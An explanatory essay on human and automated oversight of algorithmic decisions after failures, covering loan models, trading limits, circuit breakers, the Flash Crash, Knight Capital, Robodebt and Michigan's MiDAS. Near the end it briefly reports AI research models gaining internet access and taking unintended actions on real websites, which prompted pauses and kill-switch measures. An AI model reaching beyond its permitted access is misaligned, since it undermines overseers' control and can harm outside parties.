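# Human and automated oversight of high-stakes algorithmic decisions after failures

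## Automated decisions, failures and the ways to respond

Software now makes or largely determines many decisions that bankers, traders, officials and doctors once made themselves. It refuses loans, places trades, stops benefit payments and sorts medical scans by urgency. When it fails badly, the organisation that runs it has to decide how much of the work to return to people, and who or what should check the rest. The possible arrangements, known collectively as oversight, include limits on what the software may do, staff who monitor it or approve its output, and other software that checks it.

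A hypothetical bank uses a statistical model to decide on small personal loans. On a Friday, its auditors report that 20 of 100 recent refusals were wrong because the applicants met the bank's own lending standard. Several hundred new applications will be waiting on Monday morning. The bank could switch the model off and have people read the applications, keep the model and ask loan officers to approve each refusal, or buy a second program to check the first. Each option would take money or time and may still leave some wrong refusals in place. The sensible choice depends a good deal on why the 20 refusals were wrong, which the bank may well not know by Monday.

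### What counts as an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision that software makes or largely determines. The software may follow fixed rules, apply a statistical model, or be an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each one. The definition includes decisions that a person signs but a score has already settled. In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (Baum and Laux, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, 2026).

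Legal definitions are often narrower. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets three conditions: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human has a meaningful part in it. The ICO does not count a payment system's rejection of a type of card as the system's decision, because the system only applies a rule that a human chose. California's test is whether technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to the state's privacy agency, the CPPA. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes California's requirements for a human reviewer to count as involved: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The ICO's requirements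 are similar, but the reviewer must also meet them for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks do not qualify, because unchecked cases remain fully automated.

Figures on how common such decisions are depend heavily on these definitions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) says that 1% of UK businesses used them in 2024, and 10% of large firms, but the ICO suspects that many others keep a person in the process and call the result "decision support". Such decisions are much more common in finance. In a 2024 Bank of England survey, reported by The Stack, 55% of the AI uses at financial firms involved some automated decision-making, though only 2% were fully autonomous. Those are still the published figures, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, and practice has probably changed since. The trade publication PYMNTS reported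 in *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) that by October 2026 banks were using AI to score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake could seriously damage someone's money, health, liberty or livelihood, or could threaten a firm or a market. The ICO's examples of significant decisions include the automatic refusal of online credit and a freeze on a bank account. The stakes depend little on how sophisticated the software is, a point made by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, in the framework for examiners released with its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US administration's current name for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests ranking risk by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has handed over and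 the degree of human oversight. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

### Three kinds of failure

A failure is a wrong decision, or a series of them, with a cause that will produce more wrong decisions if nobody acts. One bad outcome is not enough to show a failure, because a borrower with good prospects can lose a job the month after taking out a loan, which no lender could have known. The causes of failures fall into three groups, and any of them could have produced the auditors' 20 refusals.

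A coding or deployment fault means the software does not do what its designers intended. Suppose an update makes the bank's system read monthly income as annual, so that applicants who enter a monthly figure appear to earn a twelfth of their pay. A faulty deployment crippled the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Such faults often begin abruptly on the day of a change, and restoring the previous version may end them.

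A model can also run exactly as programmed and still be wrong for some cases. If the bank fitted its model mostly to salaried borrowers, the model may misjudge the self-employed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, describes models as simplified representations that rest on assumptions, and warns that their performance may change with products, clients or market conditions. This kind of error is harder to spot because most decisions are still right. It is harder still in lending, because the usual test compares a model's output with what later happened, and a bank cannot see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Wrongly granted loans eventually show up as defaults, but someone has to look for wrongful refusals, as the auditors did.

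The last possibility is that a correct system is used wrongly or unlawfully. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators say that even an accurate model carries high risk when a bank misapplies it. The imaginary bank might have used a model built for car loans on small-business owners. Or its data might stand in for something the law forbids it to consider. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by averaging people's income, is an example of unlawful use because the government had no lawful basis for the calculation.

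The right response depends on the cause of the failure, because a fix for one cause can be useless against another. In lending, for example, restoring last month's software does not help self-employed applicants if last month's model also misjudged them. A program that checks only the arithmetic will not catch refusals based on an unlawful rule, and neither will a loan officer whose instructions contain the same rule.

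In the US, the regulators' April 2026 guidance excludes purely rule-based software, generative AI and AI agents, and it sets no enforceable standards. The OCC's November framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The April guidance would not cover a plain coding fault in a bank's rule-based system, though the bank's general duty to run a sound business would still apply.

### Four responses

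The bank can limit or stop the system. It might cap the size of loan the model may decide on, exclude self-employed applicants, hold all refusals for a week, or switch the model off. The Federal Reserve guidance lists limits on use and closer monitoring as suitable controls when a bank has to use a model before validating it. For a model that no longer performs as expected, it lists recalibration, redevelopment and overlays, which are adjustments to the model's output. Repairing a model through recalibration or redevelopment takes time, but a limit works before anyone understands the fault.

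The bank can return decisions to loan officers, who then decide from the application itself, with or without seeing the model's score. This assumes that the bank still has enough officers who know how to do the job.

One response to a failure is to have people oversee the system. The software keeps producing decisions, and staff either approve each one or monitor them and step in when needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk against the goals of the oversight, decides what to do, and either intervenes or leaves the system alone. A reviewer can intervene by overriding the machine's decision, which means replacing it with another. An overseer can also escalate a problem. For example, a loan officer who has overridden five refusals of self-employed applicants in a morning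 should tell the people who maintain the model, because the overrides don't fix whatever is causing the refusals.

Finally, it can add automated checks, which are software that inspects another system's decisions and can flag, block or reverse them. A check might recompute income from payslips, compare refusal rates between groups of applicants, or have a second AI model read the file. Such checks can cover every case at any hour. They help less if their errors are correlated with the first system's, meaning that both go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

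The bank can combine these responses. For example, it could hold every refusal on Monday, have officers decide the urgent ones, and let the rest wait until someone finds the cause.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system that keeps running can have a human in the loop, who must approve each decision before it takes effect, or a human on the loop, who watches the system and can intervene but does not approve each decision. Some authors add a more distant position, such as the human "over the loop" in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the positions to risk. They want human involvement in the decisions of high- and medium-risk systems, and consider monitoring sufficient for low-risk ones. They concede that review causes delay, which can do harm when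 a decision is urgent.

In practice, people use the terms loosely. A manager who could in theory overrule a hiring algorithm but never does is often called a human in the loop. Baum and Laux propose a more precise test, which asks whether the system would still produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it wouldn't, the person is part of making the decision, a role they compare to a gate. If it would, and the person could change or stop the decision, the person is correcting a running system, which they compare to a switch.

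The bank's officer controls a gate if a refusal letter goes out only after the officer clicks "approve", and a switch if the letter goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between the two, although the screens might look almost identical and a well-known scale of automation from 2000 places approval and a timed veto on neighbouring steps. If the officer is ill, for example, letters pile up behind the gate, whereas with the switch they all go out, including wrong refusals.

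Corrections also differ in timing. An officer may stop a letter before it takes effect, even after it has sat in a batch overnight. Someone who reads last week's log can change only future decisions. A person can also set bounds in advance and revise them based on results, which is the only kind of human correction that works for something as fast as a car's emergency brake.

None of this guarantees that people pay attention. An officer who approves every refusal without reading it is in the loop but oversees nothing. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, without adequate checking, can affect people in both positions. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the word "oversight" for people who are prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene in it from outside the normal decision process. They conclude that a well-run switch, which is how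 they read the EU AI Act's demand for effective oversight, may protect people better than the human presence that EU data protection law seems to require. Their argument rests on a definition that fits ordinary usage a little awkwardly, since an officer who reads every refusal carefully is surely overseeing something. They reply that one person can hold both roles, but that it is hard to keep a critical distance from a process one is also operating.

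### Misses and false alarms

Any check, human or automated, can err in two directions. A miss is a wrong decision that the check lets through. A false alarm is a correct decision that the check flags as wrong. Suppose the bank tries out a check on the auditors' 100 refusals and gets this result:

| | Check flags it | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal was wrong | 15 (caught) | 5 (misses) | 20 |
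| Refusal was correct | 16 (false alarms) | 64 (rightly passed) | 80 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The check catches three-quarters of the wrong refusals. But only 15 of its 31 flags are real errors, so an officer who follows up every flag spends about half the time on refusals that were correct.

The bank could make the check more sensitive. If it then caught 18 of the 20 wrong refusals and raised 40 false alarms, it would miss three fewer wrong refusals than before but raise 24 more false alarms. At 20 minutes each, the extra false alarms would take eight hours of staff time. Measures of accuracy can't determine whether three people's loans are worth that time, because the answer depends on values and costs.

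Repairing the model also makes the check's flags less likely to be right. If only 20 refusals in every 1,000 are wrong, the original check, with the same error rates, catches 15 of them and raises 196 false alarms among the other 980, so about 7% of its flags are right. As the model improves, a larger share of the checker's effort goes into false alarms, and it becomes easier to start dismissing flags without examining them.

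False alarms and misses seldom do equal harm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) deals with a stark case in which a false alarm may only brake the train and cause a delay, while a miss leaves a person undetected on the track. In lending, the difference is smaller and depends on what a flag does. If a flag only sends the file to an officer, a false alarm wastes some time, but if it automatically reverses the refusal, a false alarm gives a loan to someone who should not have one. Checking only refusals will never reveal the loans that the model wrongly granted.

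### Safety, efficiency and accountability

Measures for comparing the responses include safety and efficiency. Safety is how well a response prevents harm. This depends on the size of each harm that gets through as well as the number of misses, because one missed trading error can do more harm than a thousand missed refusals. Efficiency covers the response's cost, the delay it causes and the correct decisions it blocks.

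Accountability requires someone who can explain the outcome, correct it and answer for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a test called tracing, under which a decision must lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who could neither understand nor influence the system fails the test, however clearly the bank has documented that manager's responsibility. The advocacy group Better Markets complained that the OCC's framework fails to address fair-lending risk when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). After a refusal based on rental history, an applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record, as PYMNTS explains.

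The measures can conflict. If officers must approve every refusal, each letter carries a person's name, but an officer who cannot see why the model refused an application cannot explain the decision. If the bank freezes all lending on Monday, it sends no wrong refusals, but an applicant who needs the money by Wednesday still does not get it.

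## Limits, circuit breakers and kill switches

Limits are often the first response to a failure. Financial markets have long used them because trading software can place thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one. A pre-trade limit blocks an individual order before it reaches the market. A circuit breaker automatically pauses trading when prices move beyond a set threshold, and a kill switch immediately stops one system's activity.

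### How the controls work

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 10,000 shares in a company at the current price of $20. The broker's software first checks that the order's price is within, say, 5% of the current price. If the fund had typed $200 by mistake, the software would send the order back with a reason. Next it checks size and value. This order is worth $200,000 and passes a limit of $1 million, but if the fund had mistakenly typed a million shares, the order would be worth $20 million and the software would reject it.

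The software then adds the order to the fund's other trades and waiting orders, and compares the total with the fund's credit limit. It also compares the broker's own total exposure with the capital the broker can put at risk. A program called a router then splits the fund's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sends them to wherever shares are for sale. The exchange may run its own checks before it matches a child order with a seller.

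The position of a check in this sequence matters as much as its threshold. If the router malfunctions and sends the same child order a thousand times, the checks before the router have already run. A price and size check after the router would pass every duplicate, since each is small and sensibly priced. To catch this fault, the software has to compare the total leaving the router with the total that entered it.

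Tight limits also raise false alarms. A fund that intends to buy a million shares has to call the broker and explain. Some firms therefore use soft limits, which warn the trader but let them dismiss the warning. A Citigroup trader did so in 2022.

A circuit breaker compares prices with a reference level and takes no account of who is trading or why, so it responds in the same way whether software has malfunctioned or a war has made shares worth less. The current US rule for the whole stock market uses the previous day's close of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. If the index closed at 5,000, a fall of 7% to 4,650 stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings a second pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. During a pause, traders can read the news, cancel orders and find money for new ones. Exchanges then reopen with an auction, which gathers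 the waiting orders for each share and sets a single price.

A kill switch acts on one firm, one trading desk or one program. Either a person presses it or software triggers it, for example when losses pass a threshold. The firm's systems then block new orders from the program and cancel its unfilled orders on exchanges. Completed trades still stand. If the program has just bought $50 million of shares and is about to sell futures to offset the risk, the switch leaves the firm holding the shares with no offset, and someone has to close the position.

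### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and regained most of the loss within minutes. About $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash to a large investor who wanted to protect a holding of shares. The investor assigned an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

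That setting created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would sell 9,000 in the next. Its sales, and quick resales by firms that bought the contracts, added to the volume and so raised its next quota. The same investor had once made a similar sale partly by hand and partly with algorithms that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the sale took about 20 minutes. Ordinary pre-trade limits were of little use, because the investor intended to sell 75,000 contracts and each order was valid on its own.

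By 2:45 pm there were too few buyers. In the preceding 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 contracts net, including some 35,000 from the algorithm, while investors adding to theirs had bought about 50,000. Waiting orders to buy SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level.

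At 2:45:28, CME Group's futures exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Software called stop logic triggered the pause. It guards against a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. When buyers are scarce, one such sale can push the price low enough to set off another. According to IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, the stop logic activated when the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened considerably.

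Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the five-second pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The algorithm kept selling as the price rose, and by 2:51 it had sold the rest of its contracts, about 40,000, which was more than it had sold before the pause.

CME Group (2010) says the pause brought back buyers and so caused the recovery. CME owns the exchange, so it has an interest in that explanation, and Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME two weeks after the crash, maintained that its markets had functioned properly. A single afternoon can't show whether buyers would have come back at 2:46 without the pause. But the big sale was still under way when prices recovered, so its end can't explain the recovery, and this makes CME's explanation more plausible.

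CME's figures also leave room for doubt about how much of the crash one seller could have caused. Duffy reported that traders exchanged about 1.6 million E-minis in the hour around the crash, so the seller's 75,000 contracts were less than 5% of the total. If the pause did work, it did so without anyone first having to determine how much the seller had contributed.

Individual shares had no such common pause, and a second shortage of buyers hit them at about the same time. Some trading firms kept placeholder quotes in the market at absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept. Once the serious orders had gone, an investor's sale could go through at a penny. CME Group called for an end to these quotes and for fixed rules on cancelling plainly mistaken trades. The existing market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the Dow did not fall far enough. CNNMoney reported that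 in June the SEC approved a circuit breaker for single shares, which required every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The Flash Crash began with software that followed its user's instructions. Two years later, the broker Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its own software. The fullest account is the SEC's 2013 order settling the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

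Knight's router contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, if anyone switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders after the customer's order was complete.

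In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg. It reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July Knight began installing the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

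The first signs came before the market opened on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails to a group of staff at about 8:01 am. The 97 emails referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the completions, but that information did not reach the router. According to the SEC's press release (SEC, 2013), the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The settlement order gives a similar figure for completed trades, which were in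 the shares of 154 companies.

At the open, senior staff noticed the growing position on Knight's main risk screen, which showed positions but not their limits, so viewers had to know the limits by heart. The screen produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares were also accumulating in an account that held leftovers from several sources, which made it hard to tell where they were coming from.

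Technology staff then looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. But the fault was in the earlier version, so orders began to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others, mostly by mistake. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors paid too much and some got a bargain. The following July, Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

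### Which control would have stopped it

Several controls could have prevented the loss or cut it short, but some required Knight to foresee more than others did. A second technician could have spotted the missed server, and according to the SEC's order, this simple double-check could have averted the whole event. A procedure for acting on the emails could also have averted it. Both would have dealt with the fault at its source, but double-checking an installation doesn't help when a router fails for some other reason.

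Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have covered many more faults. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, any further purchase is wrong, whatever the cause, so the check would work even if no one knew about Power Peg. Knight had checks on the systems that fed the router but did not adequately check the orders the router sent out.

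An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would also have stopped the router, though a little later. The account where the shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. On average, Knight added almost $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second that morning. At that rate, even a limit of $250 million would have stopped the router in under two minutes. A $2 million limit might have stopped trading unnecessarily on ordinary days, because the account also held other leftover positions. A firm that keeps stopping for no good reason will be tempted to raise the limit or disconnect it. But Knight knew how to build such a stop, since one of its trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when they lost too much.

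Knight had a price limit, which kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. Even if it had applied, it would not have caught duplicates at sensible prices. A circuit breaker for single shares has the same weakness, since a router can do a lot of damage in shares that move by only 6% or 7%.

A manual kill switch might have helped, but only if someone had been ready to use it. The SEC found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and Knight had given them none. Disconnecting a broker of that size would have been a serious step, and staff who believed they were about to find the fault had a reason to wait, even though Knight was losing about $10 million a minute on average.

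The law already required most of these controls. The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, and Knight had to comply from July 2011, with some parts delayed until November 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, fall outside sensible ranges of price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

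Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system concerned but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC treated this as a violation in itself, although it accepted that the wording was accidental.

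Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule, a small sum compared with what the software had already cost it. It also had to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls, including the links between capital limits and order entry.

### The rules that followed

The single-share circuit breaker of June 2010 paused trading only after a price had moved, so one mistaken trade could trigger it, and that trade stood unless someone cancelled it. From April 2013, US exchanges replaced it in stages with "limit up–limit down" price bands, which block trades outside a set range. For a large company's share, the band normally runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. The bands are wider for smaller companies. If the market stays at the edge of the band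 for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes and reopens with an auction.

The bands now prevent sales at a penny like those in 2010. But they would not have stopped Knight's router from buying the same share thousands of times at $40.50, and a firm's own controls still have to catch that sort of fault.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018 as part of the MiFID II reform of financial markets, place more detailed requirements on the trading firm. A firm must test its algorithms before using them and set pre-trade limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages it sends. It must also have "kill functionality" that can cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. Its monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, whereas Knight's staff had to work out for themselves that a figure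 on a screen was over the limit. Exchanges must be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply.

### When a stop makes things worse

On the morning of 24 August 2015, US shares fell steeply at the opening after heavy losses in China, and price bands triggered almost 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Exchange-traded funds hold a collection of shares and are themselves traded like a share. Their prices normally stay close to the value of their holdings because trading firms buy a fund when it is cheaper than its holdings and sell it when it is more expensive. That morning, many of those shares had not started trading or were paused, so the firms could not tell what the funds were worth and many held back. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned, then paused, reopened and paused again.

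Each pause followed its own rule, but when a price stops updating in one place, that information is missing somewhere else. US exchanges kept the bands and changed how shares reopen after a pause.

China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016, its stock markets began using a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if the move reached 7%. The index fell by 5% that day. Within minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

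These events fit a theory that economists call the magnet effect, in which a circuit breaker causes some of the falls it is meant to interrupt. If investors expect the market to close once it is down 7%, anyone who may need to sell has a reason to sell at 5% or 6%, while they still can. Their sales push the price towards the threshold, which gives other investors the same reason to sell. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a formal version of the argument in 1994.

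China's two bad days are weak evidence for the theory, since investors were also worried about the economy and a falling currency, and the market might have dropped by 7% without any rule. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably did matter, because after the first pause investors had only two percentage points in which to get out. In the US, the gap between the first and second thresholds is six points. The 7% pause was triggered there on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the market did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them. Four days in a different country and crisis are limited evidence, but they suggest that the position of the thresholds deserves much of the blame for what happened in China, and more of it than the use of pauses.

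### Stops for AI systems

In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech to a conference of central bankers, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden considered what would happen if AI agents took over more trading (Breeden, 2026). Firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but Breeden said that this could change quickly, and that agents that respond alike to the same trigger could make a bad day in the markets worse. The Bank is experimenting with simulated markets, together with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. Breeden said that this work could explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if "faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

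Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose a design. Existing circuit breakers stop AI agents along with everyone else once prices have moved far enough. A new stop would improve on them if it could act earlier or halt only the faulty agents. To do that, someone would need to know which orders came from which models and be able to recognise a fault across many firms at once. For much of an hour, Knight could not work out where its own orders were coming from.

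The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record another worry, raised by experts from finance, technology and universities, that agents might make decisions too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers as firms now use them. The two cases above suggest that this is mainly a problem for switches that a person has to press. The futures exchange's software needed no human decision in 2010, while Knight's staff were still investigating after half an hour. Breeden also doubted that a human could realistically be in the loop for every action an agent takes.

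In the June *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), the group working on contagion between firms stressed clearly defined limits on what an agent may do, which resembles the pre-trade approach. A member suggested kill switches for AI agents that drive the behaviour of large numbers of consumers. Another group proposed that firms choose in advance their containment measures, the signals that reveal a failure and the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it. Knight's staff had none of these to work from. The minutes give the members' views and are not a guide to the Bank's future policy.

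The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote about the wider subject in an essay on 30 September. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) presented the essay as a call for a kill switch, but the passages quoted elsewhere in the press are more general. According to *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026), Bailey argued that society must be able to intervene in the most advanced AI systems, and that rigorous testing before and after their release is a sensible way to make sure that intervention is "both possible and effective". He did not think regulation was the right place to start. *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) adds that regulators could in time turn the test results into standards for the financial system. The argument for testing also applies to trading stops, because a kill switch that nobody has tried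 under load may fail when it is needed.

AI developers have recently paused or restricted some of their own work. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company wrote that it now trains such models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic reported in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that it had suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after its models took unintended actions on real websites. Removing internet access is a limit set in advance, so it works even if nobody notices a problem. OpenAI's central system is a kill switch.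 Knight's router would have sent about 50,000 more orders in 35 seconds, but whether that is fast enough for an AI model depends on what the model can reach in the meantime.

In February, some members of the Bank of England's consortium had a different concern, that a kill switch might unintentionally disrupt critical functions. Trading pauses avoid much of this problem because most buyers and sellers can wait 15 minutes. If a bank switches off an agent that processes payments, its customers still have rent and wages to pay that day, so the bank needs simpler software or trained staff to take over.

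## Returning decisions to people

A bank that switches off a faulty lending model still has applicants waiting for an answer. If loan officers take over, they can decide without the model's score, which might otherwise sway them.

### What withdrawal involves

Suppose the imaginary bank receives 400 applications a day and an officer needs 40 minutes to decide one. An officer gets through about ten in a seven-hour day, so the bank needs nearly 40 officers to keep up. If it has only ten, about 300 applications join the queue each day, and after a working week nearly 1,500 people are waiting. The bank can hire, but new officers need training, and the people who could train them may have left when the bank automated their work. The queue is shorter if the bank returns only some decisions to officers. For example, officers could decide only the applications from self-employed people, provided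 the bank knows that the errors are in that group.

Switching the model off protects only future applicants. The auditors found that 20 of 100 refusals were wrong. If those 100 were a random sample and the model refused 5,000 people last year, the bank probably turned away about 1,000 of them wrongly, though with such a small sample the true number could easily be 600 or 1,400. To find out which refusals were wrong, someone has to reopen all 5,000 files, which is about two years' work for one officer. Some of the wrongly refused applicants will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate in the meantime, and a late approval won't recover the extra interest they have already paid.

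When an automated decision imposes a debt or a penalty, the organisation may also have to refund what people paid. Two governments have had to do this on a large scale.

### Robodebt

Australians who receive certain welfare benefits must report their income every fortnight. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, the Department of Human Services began a scheme in 2015, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. If the estimate didn't match what the person had reported, the software automatically raised a debt.

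A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then stop work, claim a benefit and truthfully report no income. Averaging the year's A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumes stable earnings through the year. Many people on benefits don't have stable earnings, and students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

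Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for payslips. The department removed most of this checking and left recipients to prove the estimate wrong, sometimes years after a job had ended.

The averaging was also unlawful, and officials were warned. In January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services raised the need to change the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging. Tribunal members later rejected averaging in many individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the government continued the scheme. It ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

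Published totals for robodebt differ because they count different things. Information Age puts the number of people who received debt notices at 526,000. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and reached an A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

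The Royal Commission recommended that when government departments automate decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. One lawyer, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, took the main message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". This is only partly right. An official who asked for the student's payslips would have seen that there was no debt, but one told to divide by 26 would have raised the same unlawful debt more slowly.

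### Michigan's fraud findings

In the US state of Michigan, the unemployment agency decided some fraud cases by software alone and others with an investigator, which provides some evidence of how much difference staff make. The software, MiDAS, ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015. Its exact workings are not public, but Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* pieced together the main steps from lawyers and court documents. MiDAS compared records from employers and claimants and flagged possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website, which people no longer claiming benefits had little reason to check. Claimants had ten days to respond before a letter told them they faced a fraud charge. After a 30-day appeal period, the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

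The agency stopped making fully automated fraud decisions in August 2015 and gave the work to trained staff. It then had to go back through the old cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the result of a first, partial review, which was that 93% of the findings were wrong. This figure is still widely quoted. It covers 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency gave lower figures for the whole period in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*:

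| | Software alone | Software, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The fully automated findings were about twice as likely to be reversed as those involving investigators, but the investigators may not account for the whole difference. The agency did not assign cases at random. If investigators tended to receive the cases with stronger evidence, fewer of their findings would have been reversed even if they had added nothing.

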